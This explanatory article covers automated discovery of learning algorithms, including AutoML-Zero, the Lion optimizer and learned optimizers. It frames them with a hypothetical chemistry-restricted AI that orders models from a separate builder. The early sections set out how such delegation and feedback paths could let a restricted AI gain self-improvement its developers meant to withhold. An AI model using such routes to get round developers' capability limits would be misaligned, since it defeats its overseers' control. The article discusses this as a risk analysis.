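# Automated discovery of machine learning algorithms as a path to AI self-improvement

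## Why a restricted AI would hand model-building to another system

Automated discovery of machine learning algorithms means using computer search to find better ways of training AI models. Machine learning fits a program to data instead of relying on rules written by hand. For most of the field's history, people designed the fitting procedures themselves, but search programs now generate procedures, test them by training models, and keep the ones that score well. Because AI systems are products of such training, a search may find a procedure that improves the system that ran or requested it. One precaution would be to build an AI that knows nothing about machine learning and so can't redesign itself, but such an AI would often need machine learning to do its job.

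Suppose developers confine an AI to materials chemistry. They train it on compounds, reactions and crystal structures and leave out everything about machine learning. It is then a restricted AI: one that its developers deliberately limit to some domain and keep without knowledge they judge dangerous. Its job is to look for new semiconductors, and for that it has to estimate the band gap of compounds that nobody has made yet. (The band gap is the energy an electron must gain before it can carry current through a material.)

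Matbench, a public collection of test problems in materials prediction, includes the chemical formulas of 4,604 inorganic compounds and their experimentally measured band gaps in electronvolts (eV). The restricted AI lacks the knowledge to turn this table into a predictor, so it sends the table to a model-builder, a separate automated system that receives data and a goal and returns a trained model or a learning algorithm. It also sends an error measure, here the average absolute difference between the predicted and measured gaps. The model-builder returns a trained model, which the restricted AI uses to predict a compound's gap from its formula.

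The restricted AI in this story is hypothetical, but tools that can build models for it are real. The Materials Project, which runs a large public database of materials, documents a tool named Automatminer that works out how to describe compounds numerically, searches over model types and their settings, and needs as few as ten lines of code and no human tuning. *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (Cobelli and Sanvito, 2026) describes a more recent system that carried out almost exactly the order above. A coding agent built on GPT-5.5 received a one-line brief to predict the measured band gap from the formula alone. It had 50 attempts. In each one, it wrote down a chemical idea and coded it as a set of descriptors, which are numbers computed from the formula. A fixed program then used those numbers to train a random forest, a model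 that averages the answers of many decision trees. The agent kept an idea only if the error fell. On compounds held back from the whole search, the final model had an average error of 0.352 eV, compared with 0.407 eV for the best of three standard descriptor sets under the same procedure.

The largest gain came from descriptors for oxidation states and charge balance, which draw on chemistry, and the agent did not change the random forest. So chemical knowledge can already improve a model without changes to the learning algorithm. But GPT-5.5 also knows plenty of machine learning, and we can't tell from this experiment how an agent without that knowledge would have done.

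### Why developers would withhold the knowledge, and what it costs

An AI that can design learning algorithms might design one that trains its successor or retrains the AI itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which one system redesigns its own neural architecture, tunes its own training, designs better hardware and researches new methods of improvement, with minimal human approval. The fear is that its abilities would grow faster than anyone could devise safety measures for them. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* addresses a similar concern with an older proposal for a powerful AI that does not extensively modify itself, and includes a dispute over how meaningful that restriction is.

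Developers can try to keep an AI ignorant of how to design learning algorithms by filtering its training data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls filtering promising, and more effective against complex harmful abilities, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Designing learning algorithms is a complex ability, which counts in favour of filtering. But developers can hardly be sure they have caught every relevant passage in a very large dataset, and the same update warns of a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

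That trade-off arises early in chemistry, because one can now learn machine learning from the field's own literature. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a survey of half a million papers, found that the use of foundation models (large models pre-trained by others for general use) had recently grown fastest in chemistry and biology, by 162% and 107% a year over three years. This growth started from a low base, and even in 2024 only linguistics and computer science had adoption rates above engineering's 4.3%. The survey also leaves out smaller models like the random forest above, so it understates how much chemists depend on trained models of any kind.

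Simulating atoms is a good example of that dependence. To predict how atoms will move, a simulation needs their potential energy in each arrangement. For decades researchers calculated it from formulas with a physically motivated shape and a few numbers tuned by experts. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which a model learns the energies directly from quantum-mechanical calculations. The restricted AI could sometimes use such a model off the shelf, but a working chemist keeps needing new ones. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers the role of these general-purpose models unsettled when chemical reactions are involved, and offers fine-tuning, which is further training on the material at hand, as one way to improve accuracy.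 Cobelli and Sanvito make a similar point about predicting properties from chemical formulas, where descriptors that work for one property may not work for another.

Chemical knowledge alone does not always produce the best predictors. In *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent made 701 attempts to improve predictors for ten materials properties, searching separately for better descriptors and better models. Better descriptors helped most with lattice vibrations, while changes to the model helped more with stiffness and refractive index. Combining the best descriptor code with the best model code raised the average improvement on held-out data from 19.0% to 26.3%. An AI that could supply only the chemistry would have missed a good part of that gain unless another system supplied the model improvements.

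### What happens inside the model-builder

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the data. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs currently fit.

Take a toy model with a single parameter $w$, which predicts a compound's band gap as $w$ times the difference in electronegativity between its elements. Let the difference be 2.0, the measured gap 3.0 eV, and $w$ currently 1.0. The model predicts 2.0 eV. With the squared error as the loss $L$, the loss is 1.0. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter goes up, and here it is −4: raising $w$ lowers the loss. The optimizer is the part of the learning algorithm that decides what to do with that information. The simplest one moves each parameter a small step against its gradient,

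$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{dL}{dw},$$

where the step size $\eta$ is known as the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.05$, $w$ becomes 1.2, the prediction rises to 2.4 eV and the loss falls to 0.36. Large neural networks repeat this over billions of parameters, usually with an optimizer that also takes account of earlier gradients. Some learning algorithms use no gradients at all, the random forest among them.

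Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A better kernel gives the same answer, up to rounding, in less time.

The search also needs an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate so that they can be compared. It should score them on validation data, which the model did not train on, because a model can fit its training data closely and still fail on new data. A search can also overfit the data that guides its choices. Late in Cobelli and Sanvito's band-gap run, the agent was still lowering the error on that data by adding descriptors, until it had more than 20,000. Error on a separate validation set had stopped improving consistently, so Cobelli and Sanvito went back to an earlier version with 243 descriptors.

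### Two loops

Training one model with a given learning algorithm is the inner loop. An outer loop can run around it and change the learning algorithm according to how the training turned out. Write $A$ for a learning algorithm, $\mathcal{A}$ for all the algorithms the search may consider, and suppose there are $M$ tasks, each with training data and validation data. $A(D_i^{\text{train}})$ is the model that $A$ produces on task $i$, and $S$ is its score on the validation data, where higher is better. The outer loop looks for

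$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} S\big(A(D_i^{\text{train}}),\; D_i^{\text{val}}\big).$$

The formula selects the algorithm whose trained models do best on average. For the band-gap order, $S$ would be the negative of the average error. The search takes a lot of compute because every candidate has to train $M$ models before it gets a score. Testing a thousand candidates on ten tasks takes ten thousand training runs.

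*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent formula that minimises a loss, and points out that the two loops in it are asymmetric. The inner loop uses a learning strategy set by the outer loop and cannot change that strategy during training. The band-gap model therefore cannot affect how the builder trains models. Any improvement in how models are trained happens in the outer loop, which is part of the builder.

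The number of tasks also matters, because an algorithm chosen on few tasks may do badly on the next one. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. A builder can make several tasks from a single order by splitting the data in different ways, but a builder that fills orders for many customers and records the results has a much broader set of tasks to learn from than any one customer could provide.

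### What a builder can search over

The narrowest search covers the settings of a known method, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the number of trees in a forest. *A literature review on automated machine learning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) traces its history to 1976, when John Rice asked which algorithm is likely to perform best on a given new problem. In 1991 Ritter used a genetic algorithm to pick a neural network's settings and beat both default values and specialists tuning by hand. Kohavi and John formalised the problem in 1995. Bergstra and Bengio studied random search over settings in 2012, and a year later Auto-WEKA combined choosing an algorithm with tuning its settings, apparently the first work to use the name AutoML for this. Neural architecture search followed in 2016, when Zoph and Le had a program learn by trial and error how to lay out a network. One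 early project, the Machine Learning Toolbox of 1989 to 1993, recommended an algorithm based on users' answers about their data, so that people without expertise could use machine learning. A restricted AI is, in that respect, the kind of user these tools were meant for.

A builder may also search over the learning algorithm itself. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier searches mostly rearranged parts designed by experts, which biases the results toward what experts already know. They set out to search for whole algorithms made from basic mathematical operations. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system between these extremes, in which a language model writes complete programs but assembles them largely from standard components. More freedom did not always mean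 more accuracy. On 68 classification tasks, the system clearly beat two established AutoML tools, but against AutoGluon, the strongest of the conventional tools, it won 33 and lost 35.

Finally, a builder can keep the algorithm unchanged and search for better ways to run it, such as faster kernels or better chip designs. In the formula, the scores stay the same, but computing each one takes fewer resources.

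How widely a discovery applies depends on which of these the builder searched over. Good settings for a forest that predicts band gaps are of little use for predicting anything else. A better optimizer may help train many neural networks, possibly including the one inside the restricted AI. A faster matrix multiplication helps nearly every network that runs on the same chip, including the builder's own.

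### Improvement, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Once the restricted AI receives the band-gap model, it can do something it could not do before. This improvement comes from a larger toolchain, meaning all the software and hardware the AI relies on to do its work, while its own parameters stay the same.

Self-improvement requires a system to help change itself and keep the change. It becomes recursive when the change also makes the system better at producing further improvements. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 speculation about machines that design better machines, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the definition that separates a growing capacity to improve from gains in task performance. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the part that must change the improver, which is the mechanism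 that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. A system can get steadily better while its improver stays the same. Cobelli and Sanvito's descriptors improved over the run, but the language model that proposed them and the rule for accepting them did not.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that current systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. It does not find that existing studies establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

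*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a structural sense, for any improvement process that feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the process need not consist of one AI rewriting itself, and can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. On that view, checking that the restricted AI itself hasn't changed may not rule out self-improvement.

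While filling the band-gap order, the builder might discover an optimizer that trains neural networks with less computation, and adopt it for its own networks. The builder would then have improved itself, and if this made the next improvement easier to find, the improvement would be recursive. The restricted AI would have prompted it, even though it only needed a band gap. The developers might later retrain the restricted AI with the same optimizer to save money. The discovery would then have reached the restricted AI, which never learned any machine learning, through a feedback path, meaning any route by which an improvement reaches the system that searched for it or asked for it.

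A builder that can only tune settings would not have found that optimizer, so the risk depends heavily on which builder the AI is allowed to use. If developers keep an AI ignorant of machine learning so that it cannot improve itself, but let it order models from a powerful builder, they may have only moved the risk into the AI's tools.

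## Evolving learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

How far an automated system can get in building models on its own depends on how much machine learning knowledge people put into it. In 2020, Real and colleagues tried to put in almost none, giving AutoML-Zero only simple mathematical operations to work with. Three years later, a Google team that included three of the same researchers used a similar search to look only for a new optimizer. It found Lion, a rule that can be written in three lines. Neither system is new, but they show what trial and error can find without a language model, and other groups have had time to check Lion's first results.

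### A learning algorithm in three parts

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with a small memory. The memory has numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1), lists of numbers called vectors (v0, v1), and grids of numbers called matrices (m0, m1). Each instruction reads from some slots, applies one operation and writes the result to a slot.

The instructions are divided among three functions. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict receives the features of one example in v0 and must write a prediction to s1. Learn then receives the correct answer in s0 and may change anything in the memory. To score a candidate, the evaluator runs Setup, runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn, and then runs Predict alone on validation examples to measure the error. It repeats this on several tasks and takes the median.

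One such search produced the program below. A small "teacher" network with random weights generated the correct answers, and the goal was to find a program that could learn to imitate that network.

| Function | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | `m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)` | Fills the first layer's weights with tiny random numbers |
| | `s3 = 4.1` | Sets the learning rate |
| | `v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)` | Fills the second layer's weights |
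| Predict | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | Takes weighted sums of the features, one per hidden unit |
| | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | Replaces negative sums with zero |
| | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | Adds up the units' outputs, weighted, as the prediction |
| Learn | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | Marks each active unit with 1 and the others with 0 |
| | `s1 = s0 - s1` | Computes the error |
| | `s2 = s1 * s3` | Scales the error by the learning rate |
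| | `v2 = s2 * v3` | Works out a change for the second layer's weights |
| | `v3 = v2 * v4` | Carries the error back to the hidden units |
| | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | Works out a change for the first layer's weights |
| | `m1 = m1 + m0` | Applies the first layer's change |
| | `v4 = v2 + v4` | Applies the second layer's change |

Predict is a two-layer neural network. The step that replaces negative sums with zero is a ReLU, a standard network component. Learn is backpropagation, the usual training method, which passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

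One line of the evolved program differs from exact gradient descent, which would change each second-layer weight in proportion to the output of its hidden unit, v7. The program replaces that output with 1 for every active unit. The change still has the right sign because a ReLU's output is never negative, and that was evidently enough for the program to learn.

The search produced this program only when it had to do well on many tasks. Given a single task, it found the teacher's prediction formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants, so no learning was needed. With 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no fixed set of weights would work for all of them. A model-builder that searched over many customers' orders at once would face the same pressure to find a general method.

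Real and colleagues also built strong hints into the experiment by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network and its training need, and by fixing the number of instructions in each function.

### Mutation, selection and shortcuts

AutoML-Zero uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best candidates found so far, scores the results and keeps the better ones. It holds a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which all start empty in the main experiments. In each cycle, the search draws ten programs at random, copies the one with the best score, usually mutates the copy, and adds it to the population. It then discards the oldest program regardless of its score, so a good design lasts only if its copies keep scoring best in these draws.

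There are three kinds of mutation. The first inserts a random instruction or deletes an existing one. Deletion is twice as likely, which stops programs from bloating. The second replaces all the instructions in a function, such as Learn, with random ones. The third and mildest changes one argument of an instruction, for example by making it read from a different slot or use a constant up to twice as large.

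Since nearly all random changes are useless, the search needs to test a huge number of programs, using little compute on each. Most of the data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, each stored as a list of 3,072 numbers. A random matrix reduced each list to between 8 and 256 numbers. The tasks were also simple, since each program only had to tell two of the classes apart.

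Many mutations don't change what a program does, for instance when a new instruction writes to a slot that nothing reads. To catch these, the search first trains each program for ten steps and turns its predictions on those ten examples and ten more into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches an earlier program's, the search reuses the old score, which made it about four times faster. "Hurdles" made it another five times faster by stopping an evaluation early when a program falls short of the accuracy that the top quarter of the population reaches. Each processor core processed 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

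In the largest experiments, 10,000 processes ran in parallel for five days and exchanged programs through a central server. In a smaller test, success depended heavily on both the shortcuts and the hardware. With 1,000 processes and a basic version of the search, none of 30 runs beat a plain neural network. Adding fingerprints, hurdles, program exchange between parallel populations, and some extra tasks from handwritten digits raised the success rate to 53%. This full version succeeded in 10% of runs with 100 processes and in none with ten.

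### What the searches found

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues measured how rare by generating programs at random and counting those that beat a hand-designed reference. On linear regression, about one program in ten million did, even after the group had limited the operations to the necessary ones. On some other very simple tasks, one in a trillion did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. On data from the teacher networks, random search found no good programs.

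In the more ambitious experiments, the search started from empty programs and could use 58 operations to build Predict and Learn. Real and colleagues ran it on 36 of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used the other nine to choose among the results. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer network on those nine unseen pairs. They then tested the best algorithm on full-size images and other datasets, and gave the baselines as much computation for tuning as they had used to find and tune the evolved algorithm.

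| Two-class tasks from | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Best evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

These gains are real, but the two-layer network was a weak baseline, far simpler than the image classifiers of 2020. AutoML-Zero's programs could not express some of the techniques those classifiers relied on, such as convolution, which applies one small filter across an entire image.

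The winning algorithm contained several ideas that researchers already knew. It added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy copies of the input together through a weight matrix, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had during training. Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11 points, the largest drop of any, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16.

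In another set of experiments, the group started the population from the two-layer network and varied the training conditions. When programs had only 80 examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, which makes it harder to memorise the data, but none of 30 did so with 800 examples. When programs had to train quickly, with 10 passes over the data, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 given 100 passes. Both are well-known remedies for those conditions. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 searches computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, though nobody knows why that helps.

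### What people had already decided

Real and colleagues chose their 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum up to calculus. They left out derivatives, so any gradient had to be built from simpler instructions. The set still suits neural networks fairly well, because it includes matrix multiplication, a maximum that can serve as a ReLU, and a step function that is the ReLU's derivative.

The memory also favours some designs. Every vector in a task has as many entries as the task has features. The program processes one example at a time, so it can't use methods that compare examples within a batch. Because there are no loops, the search would have to discover each layer of a ten-layer network separately. The division into Setup, Predict and Learn already contains the idea that a learner should predict, see the answer and adjust. People also supplied the tasks, the correct answers and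 the measure of error.

People also had to fix some of the evolved programs after the search. These programs used the length of a certain vector as the learning rate, because it happened to be a good value on the small tasks. On larger images the vector was longer, so the learning rate was wrong and accuracy could collapse. They had to find that line in the code and replace the vector's length with a tunable constant.

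Some researchers in the 1980s looked for programs that improve themselves, a requirement that Real and colleagues say they dropped. Their rules for mutating and selecting programs stayed fixed, so the improver, in the sense of the previous section, never changed.

### Lion, a search for the optimizer alone

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) restricted their search far more than AutoML-Zero did, to get results useful to working engineers. They took the neural network, its gradients and the training loop as given. Each candidate was a short program, built from a set of 45 mathematical functions, that turned a gradient into a change in the weights. They preferred programs to learned optimizers, whose update rule is itself a trained neural network, because programs are easier to analyse and apply to new tasks.

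The population did not start empty. It consisted of copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer for large networks, which is a version of an earlier one called Adam. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight $w$: one of the gradient $g$, called the momentum $m$, and one of the squared gradient, $v$. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it does this:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

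Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda w$ is weight decay, a steady pull toward zero. Lion keeps only the momentum:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ at every step. AdamW and Lion both usually use $\beta_1 = 0.9$, but the usual $\beta_2$ is 0.999 for AdamW and 0.99 for Lion.

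Suppose a weight's recent gradients have been positive, with $m = 0.20$ and $v = 0.04$, and the next gradient is $g = -1.0$. Ignoring weight decay, AdamW's momentum becomes $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.08$, and $v$ becomes 0.04096, whose square root is about 0.202. The ratio is 0.395, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight falls by 0.000395. Lion computes the same 0.08 but uses only its sign for the step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight falls by 0.0001, and the stored momentum becomes $0.99 \times 0.20 - 0.01 \times 1.0 = 0.188$. The disagreement between gradients shrinks AdamW's step to 40% of its learning rate, while Lion's step stays at its full learning rate. If the new gradient had been −2.0, Lion would have computed −0.02 instead of 0.08 and taken an equally long step in the other direction. Because Lion's steps are usually larger relative to the learning rate,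 Chen and colleagues gave it a tenth of AdamW's rate in several experiments.

Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two. For one image model, AdamW needed at least 16 of Google's TPU chips, while Lion needed 8. Lion also ran 2% to 15% more steps per second.

### From twenty-minute tasks to large models

Each candidate optimizer trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one chip. One search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. It used a cache to skip duplicates, so it had to test only a tenth of them. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. Random search again did badly, and the best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

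The networks people wanted an optimizer for could take more than 10,000 times as much computation as the small tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore tested programs from the search on larger tasks to see whether progress carried over. At some point in a run, scores on the larger tasks began to fall while scores on the small ones kept rising. This is the meta-overfitting that Hospedales and colleagues warned of, except that the new tasks here were also larger. It began after 15% of the search in one run and after 90% in another. Across 50 runs, those in which it began later tended to produce better optimizers.

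The remedy was to test programs in stages. Promising ones went on to a task ten times as large, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times as large. Testing every candidate at that size would have taken too much compute.

People did the last part by hand. The program that came through the funnel contained an arcsine, a step that clipped large gradients, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result was never used. It also divided a number by its absolute value, a roundabout way to take its sign. Chen and colleagues deleted the superfluous steps, checked that quality did not drop, and rewrote the rest as Lion. They chose Lion over other programs the search found, partly because it was simple and needed little memory.

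### The first savings and the later tests

An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Chen and colleagues reported large multipliers for Lion. An image classifier trained with Lion matched a bigger one trained with AdamW using a third of the pre-training compute on one test and a fifth on another. Image generators reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On a collection of books, a language model with 731 million parameters trained twice as fast with Lion as with AdamW, and Lion's advantage grew with model size. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

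The same paper reports a weaker result for Lion in the experiment closest to how companies train language models. Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory. The Lion models scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that very large, clean datasets leave less room for one optimizer to beat another.

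Others soon found that Lion was not a drop-in replacement. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports numerical failures when its team added Lion to their training code for BERT, an older language model. With another model, T5, training diverged at higher learning rates or gave poor results until they added a form of scaling built into T5's usual optimizer.

In the most careful test, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that many reported speedups came from badly tuned baselines. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as had been claimed for many new optimizers. They therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing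 one setting at a time until nothing improved. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1, so a comparison with shared settings would have been unfair to one of them.

To measure speedups, they fitted a curve of AdamW's final loss $L$ against the number of training tokens $D$, for each model size $N$:

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

If another optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens, and AdamW would need 11 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.1. By this measure, Lion ranged from slightly faster than AdamW to about 5% slower, and its disadvantage widened as models grew. Wen and colleagues tested Lion only on models of up to 520 million parameters.

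Wen and colleagues trained only language models, so their results do not refute the savings on images. Poor tuning does not obviously explain those savings either, because Chen and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers. On language, though, the early twofold speedup seems to depend on small datasets, and it seems to shrink rather than grow as models get larger. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), however, found Lion on par with Adam, and in some cases better, when models were of moderate size and each step used a large batch of examples. Chen and colleagues had already seen Lion's dependence on batch size when one image model did best with batches of 4,096 under Lion and 256 under AdamW.

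Gains also shrink with scale for optimizers designed by people. Muon, designed in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across its directions. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers of this type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. They extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. That prediction goes well beyond their data, and some companies have chosen Muon for large models. *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, both Chinese language models, among those trained with Muon or a variant of it.

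### Where symbolic search stands now

Lion's rule survives as a component. Bolatov and colleagues show that Lion and Muon are closely related. Both pick, out of all updates $S$ up to a certain size, the one that points most steeply downhill given the smoothed gradient $\hat{G}$:

$$\arg\min_{\|S\| \le 1} \langle \hat{G}, S \rangle$$

The answer is Lion's step, the negative sign of every entry, if the size of an update means its largest single entry, and Muon's step if size means the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Muon's steps are usually better but take longer, especially when many chips share the work, so Bolatov and colleagues use Muon for every second or every fifth step and Lion for the rest. On models of 124 and 355 million parameters, the mixture reached a lower loss than either optimizer alone, and with four GPUs on a slow connection it matched Muon's final loss in a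 third less time. On the larger model, with settings copied from the smaller one, Lion alone finished between Muon and AdamW. People designed this combination, and they have not yet tried it on large models.

The search that produced Lion was poorly equipped to find Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed to build advanced optimizers such as Shampoo, and Wen and colleagues trace Muon back to that line of work. A search over programs can combine only the functions it is given, and the best ideas of the following years needed others.

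Some researchers still use evolution by random mutation. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a search that again arrived at sign-based updates, this time combined with Adam's scaling. This is mild evidence that Lion was not a chance result. But the search scored optimizers on runs of only 500 steps, and the evolved settings, which give more weight to recent gradients, may just suit short runs.

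Language models have mostly replaced random mutation as the source of proposed changes. Unlike AutoML-Zero, which made its changes at random, they can draw on the published literature. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) dates this approach to 2023 and 2024, names AlphaEvolve as the system that brought it to production scale, and mentions a catalogue of more than 180 papers.

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two traditions. Language-model agents write optimizers in a small formal language, and a compiler rejects invalid programs before any training. The resulting optimizer, RS-MR, starts from an update like Muon's and adds steps that even out the rows of the matrix and hold back unreliable blocks of it. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained with RS-MR needed 0.57% fewer bits to encode each byte of unseen text than one trained with Muon.

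In the same comparison, AdamW did about 12% worse than Muon, and Lion did worse still. This gap is hard to reconcile with the modest differences that Wen and colleagues found at nearly the same model size. One possible reason is that the optimizers were not tuned separately. Li and colleagues describe a common model, dataset and schedule, but mention no separate tuning in their main text. The runs also used only 3.15 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount suggested by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. This may have affected the results, since Wen and colleagues saw rankings change late in training.

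*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, argues that a discovery on small tasks will transfer only if those tasks resemble full-scale training in the ways that matter, including gradient statistics and hardware limits. Nobody can be sure in advance that they do. Lion came from tasks that took 20 minutes on one chip, so a model-builder that fills small orders could plausibly find a rule that works on networks thousands of times larger. But someone would have to train much larger models to learn which of its many candidates is that rule.

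## Learning rules stored in neural networks

Learned optimizers are neural networks, which makes them more flexible than a program like Lion but harder to read. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months to train one. It beat tuned alternatives on small models but fell behind them on large ones. Newer learned optimizers take only a few GPU-hours to train. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, a rule stored in a network has beaten human-designed rules, at least on Atari games.

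### A small network in place of a formula

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate. A learned optimizer puts a neural network $U$ in place of that multiplication:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, m_t, v_t, \ldots;\, \theta)$$

Here $w_t$ is one weight of the model at step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient, and $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the running averages that AdamW also keeps. The meta-parameters $\theta$ are the weights of $U$. With $U = \eta g$, the formula becomes gradient descent, whose only meta-parameter is the learning rate $\eta$.

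The same small network handles each weight of the model in turn, so it can train models of any size. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design in which the network outputs two numbers for each weight, $a$ and $b$, and the weight changes by $e^{a}b$. If $a = -7$ and $b = -0.5$, the weight falls by about 0.00046. The exponential lets modest changes in $a$ produce steps of very different sizes.

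A network that runs for every weight at every step has to be tiny. VeLO's per-weight network has two hidden layers of four units each. A larger network, with 512 units, runs once for each weight matrix and sets the weights of the tiny one. It receives summary statistics about the matrix, the current training loss, and the fraction of the training run that has passed. Even with such a small per-weight network, VeLO needs about twice as much memory as Adam.

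### Training the optimizer

Someone still has to find good values for $\theta$, a process known as meta-training. It uses the two loops from the first section, except that the learning algorithm is now a set of adjustable numbers:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i\big(w_N^{(i)}(\theta)\big)$$

An inner run trains a model on task $i$ for $N$ steps and ends with the weights $w_N^{(i)}$, which depend on $\theta$. $L_i$ is the loss of that finished model. Most earlier work averaged the loss over the whole run, but Metz and colleagues found that VeLO trained models to a lower final loss when they scored it only on the loss at the end. With this scoring, however, the loss could level off or even rise in the middle of a run.

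As $U$ is a neural network, the obvious way to improve $\theta$ is gradient descent. The trouble is that each step of an inner run depends on the one before, so the outer gradient contains long products:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_N}\left(\prod_{j=k+1}^{N}\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial w_{j-1}}\right)\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial \theta}$$

Each factor in the product measures how much a small change in the weights at one step alters the weights at the next. Over 200 steps, factors of 1.1 would multiply a change by about 190 million, while factors of 0.9 would shrink it to less than a billionth of its original size. The outer gradient therefore tends to explode or vanish.

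One remedy is to shorten the inner runs, and one early learned optimizer was trained on runs of only 20 steps. But this changes the goal, because an optimizer scored after 20 steps learns to lower the loss right away, even if that leads to a poor model after 20,000 steps.

The other remedy, evolution strategies, avoids differentiating through the run. It adds a small random change $\epsilon_k$ to the meta-parameters, trains a model, subtracts the same change, trains another, and compares the two losses:

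$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_k) - L(\theta-\epsilon_k)\big]\,\epsilon_k$$

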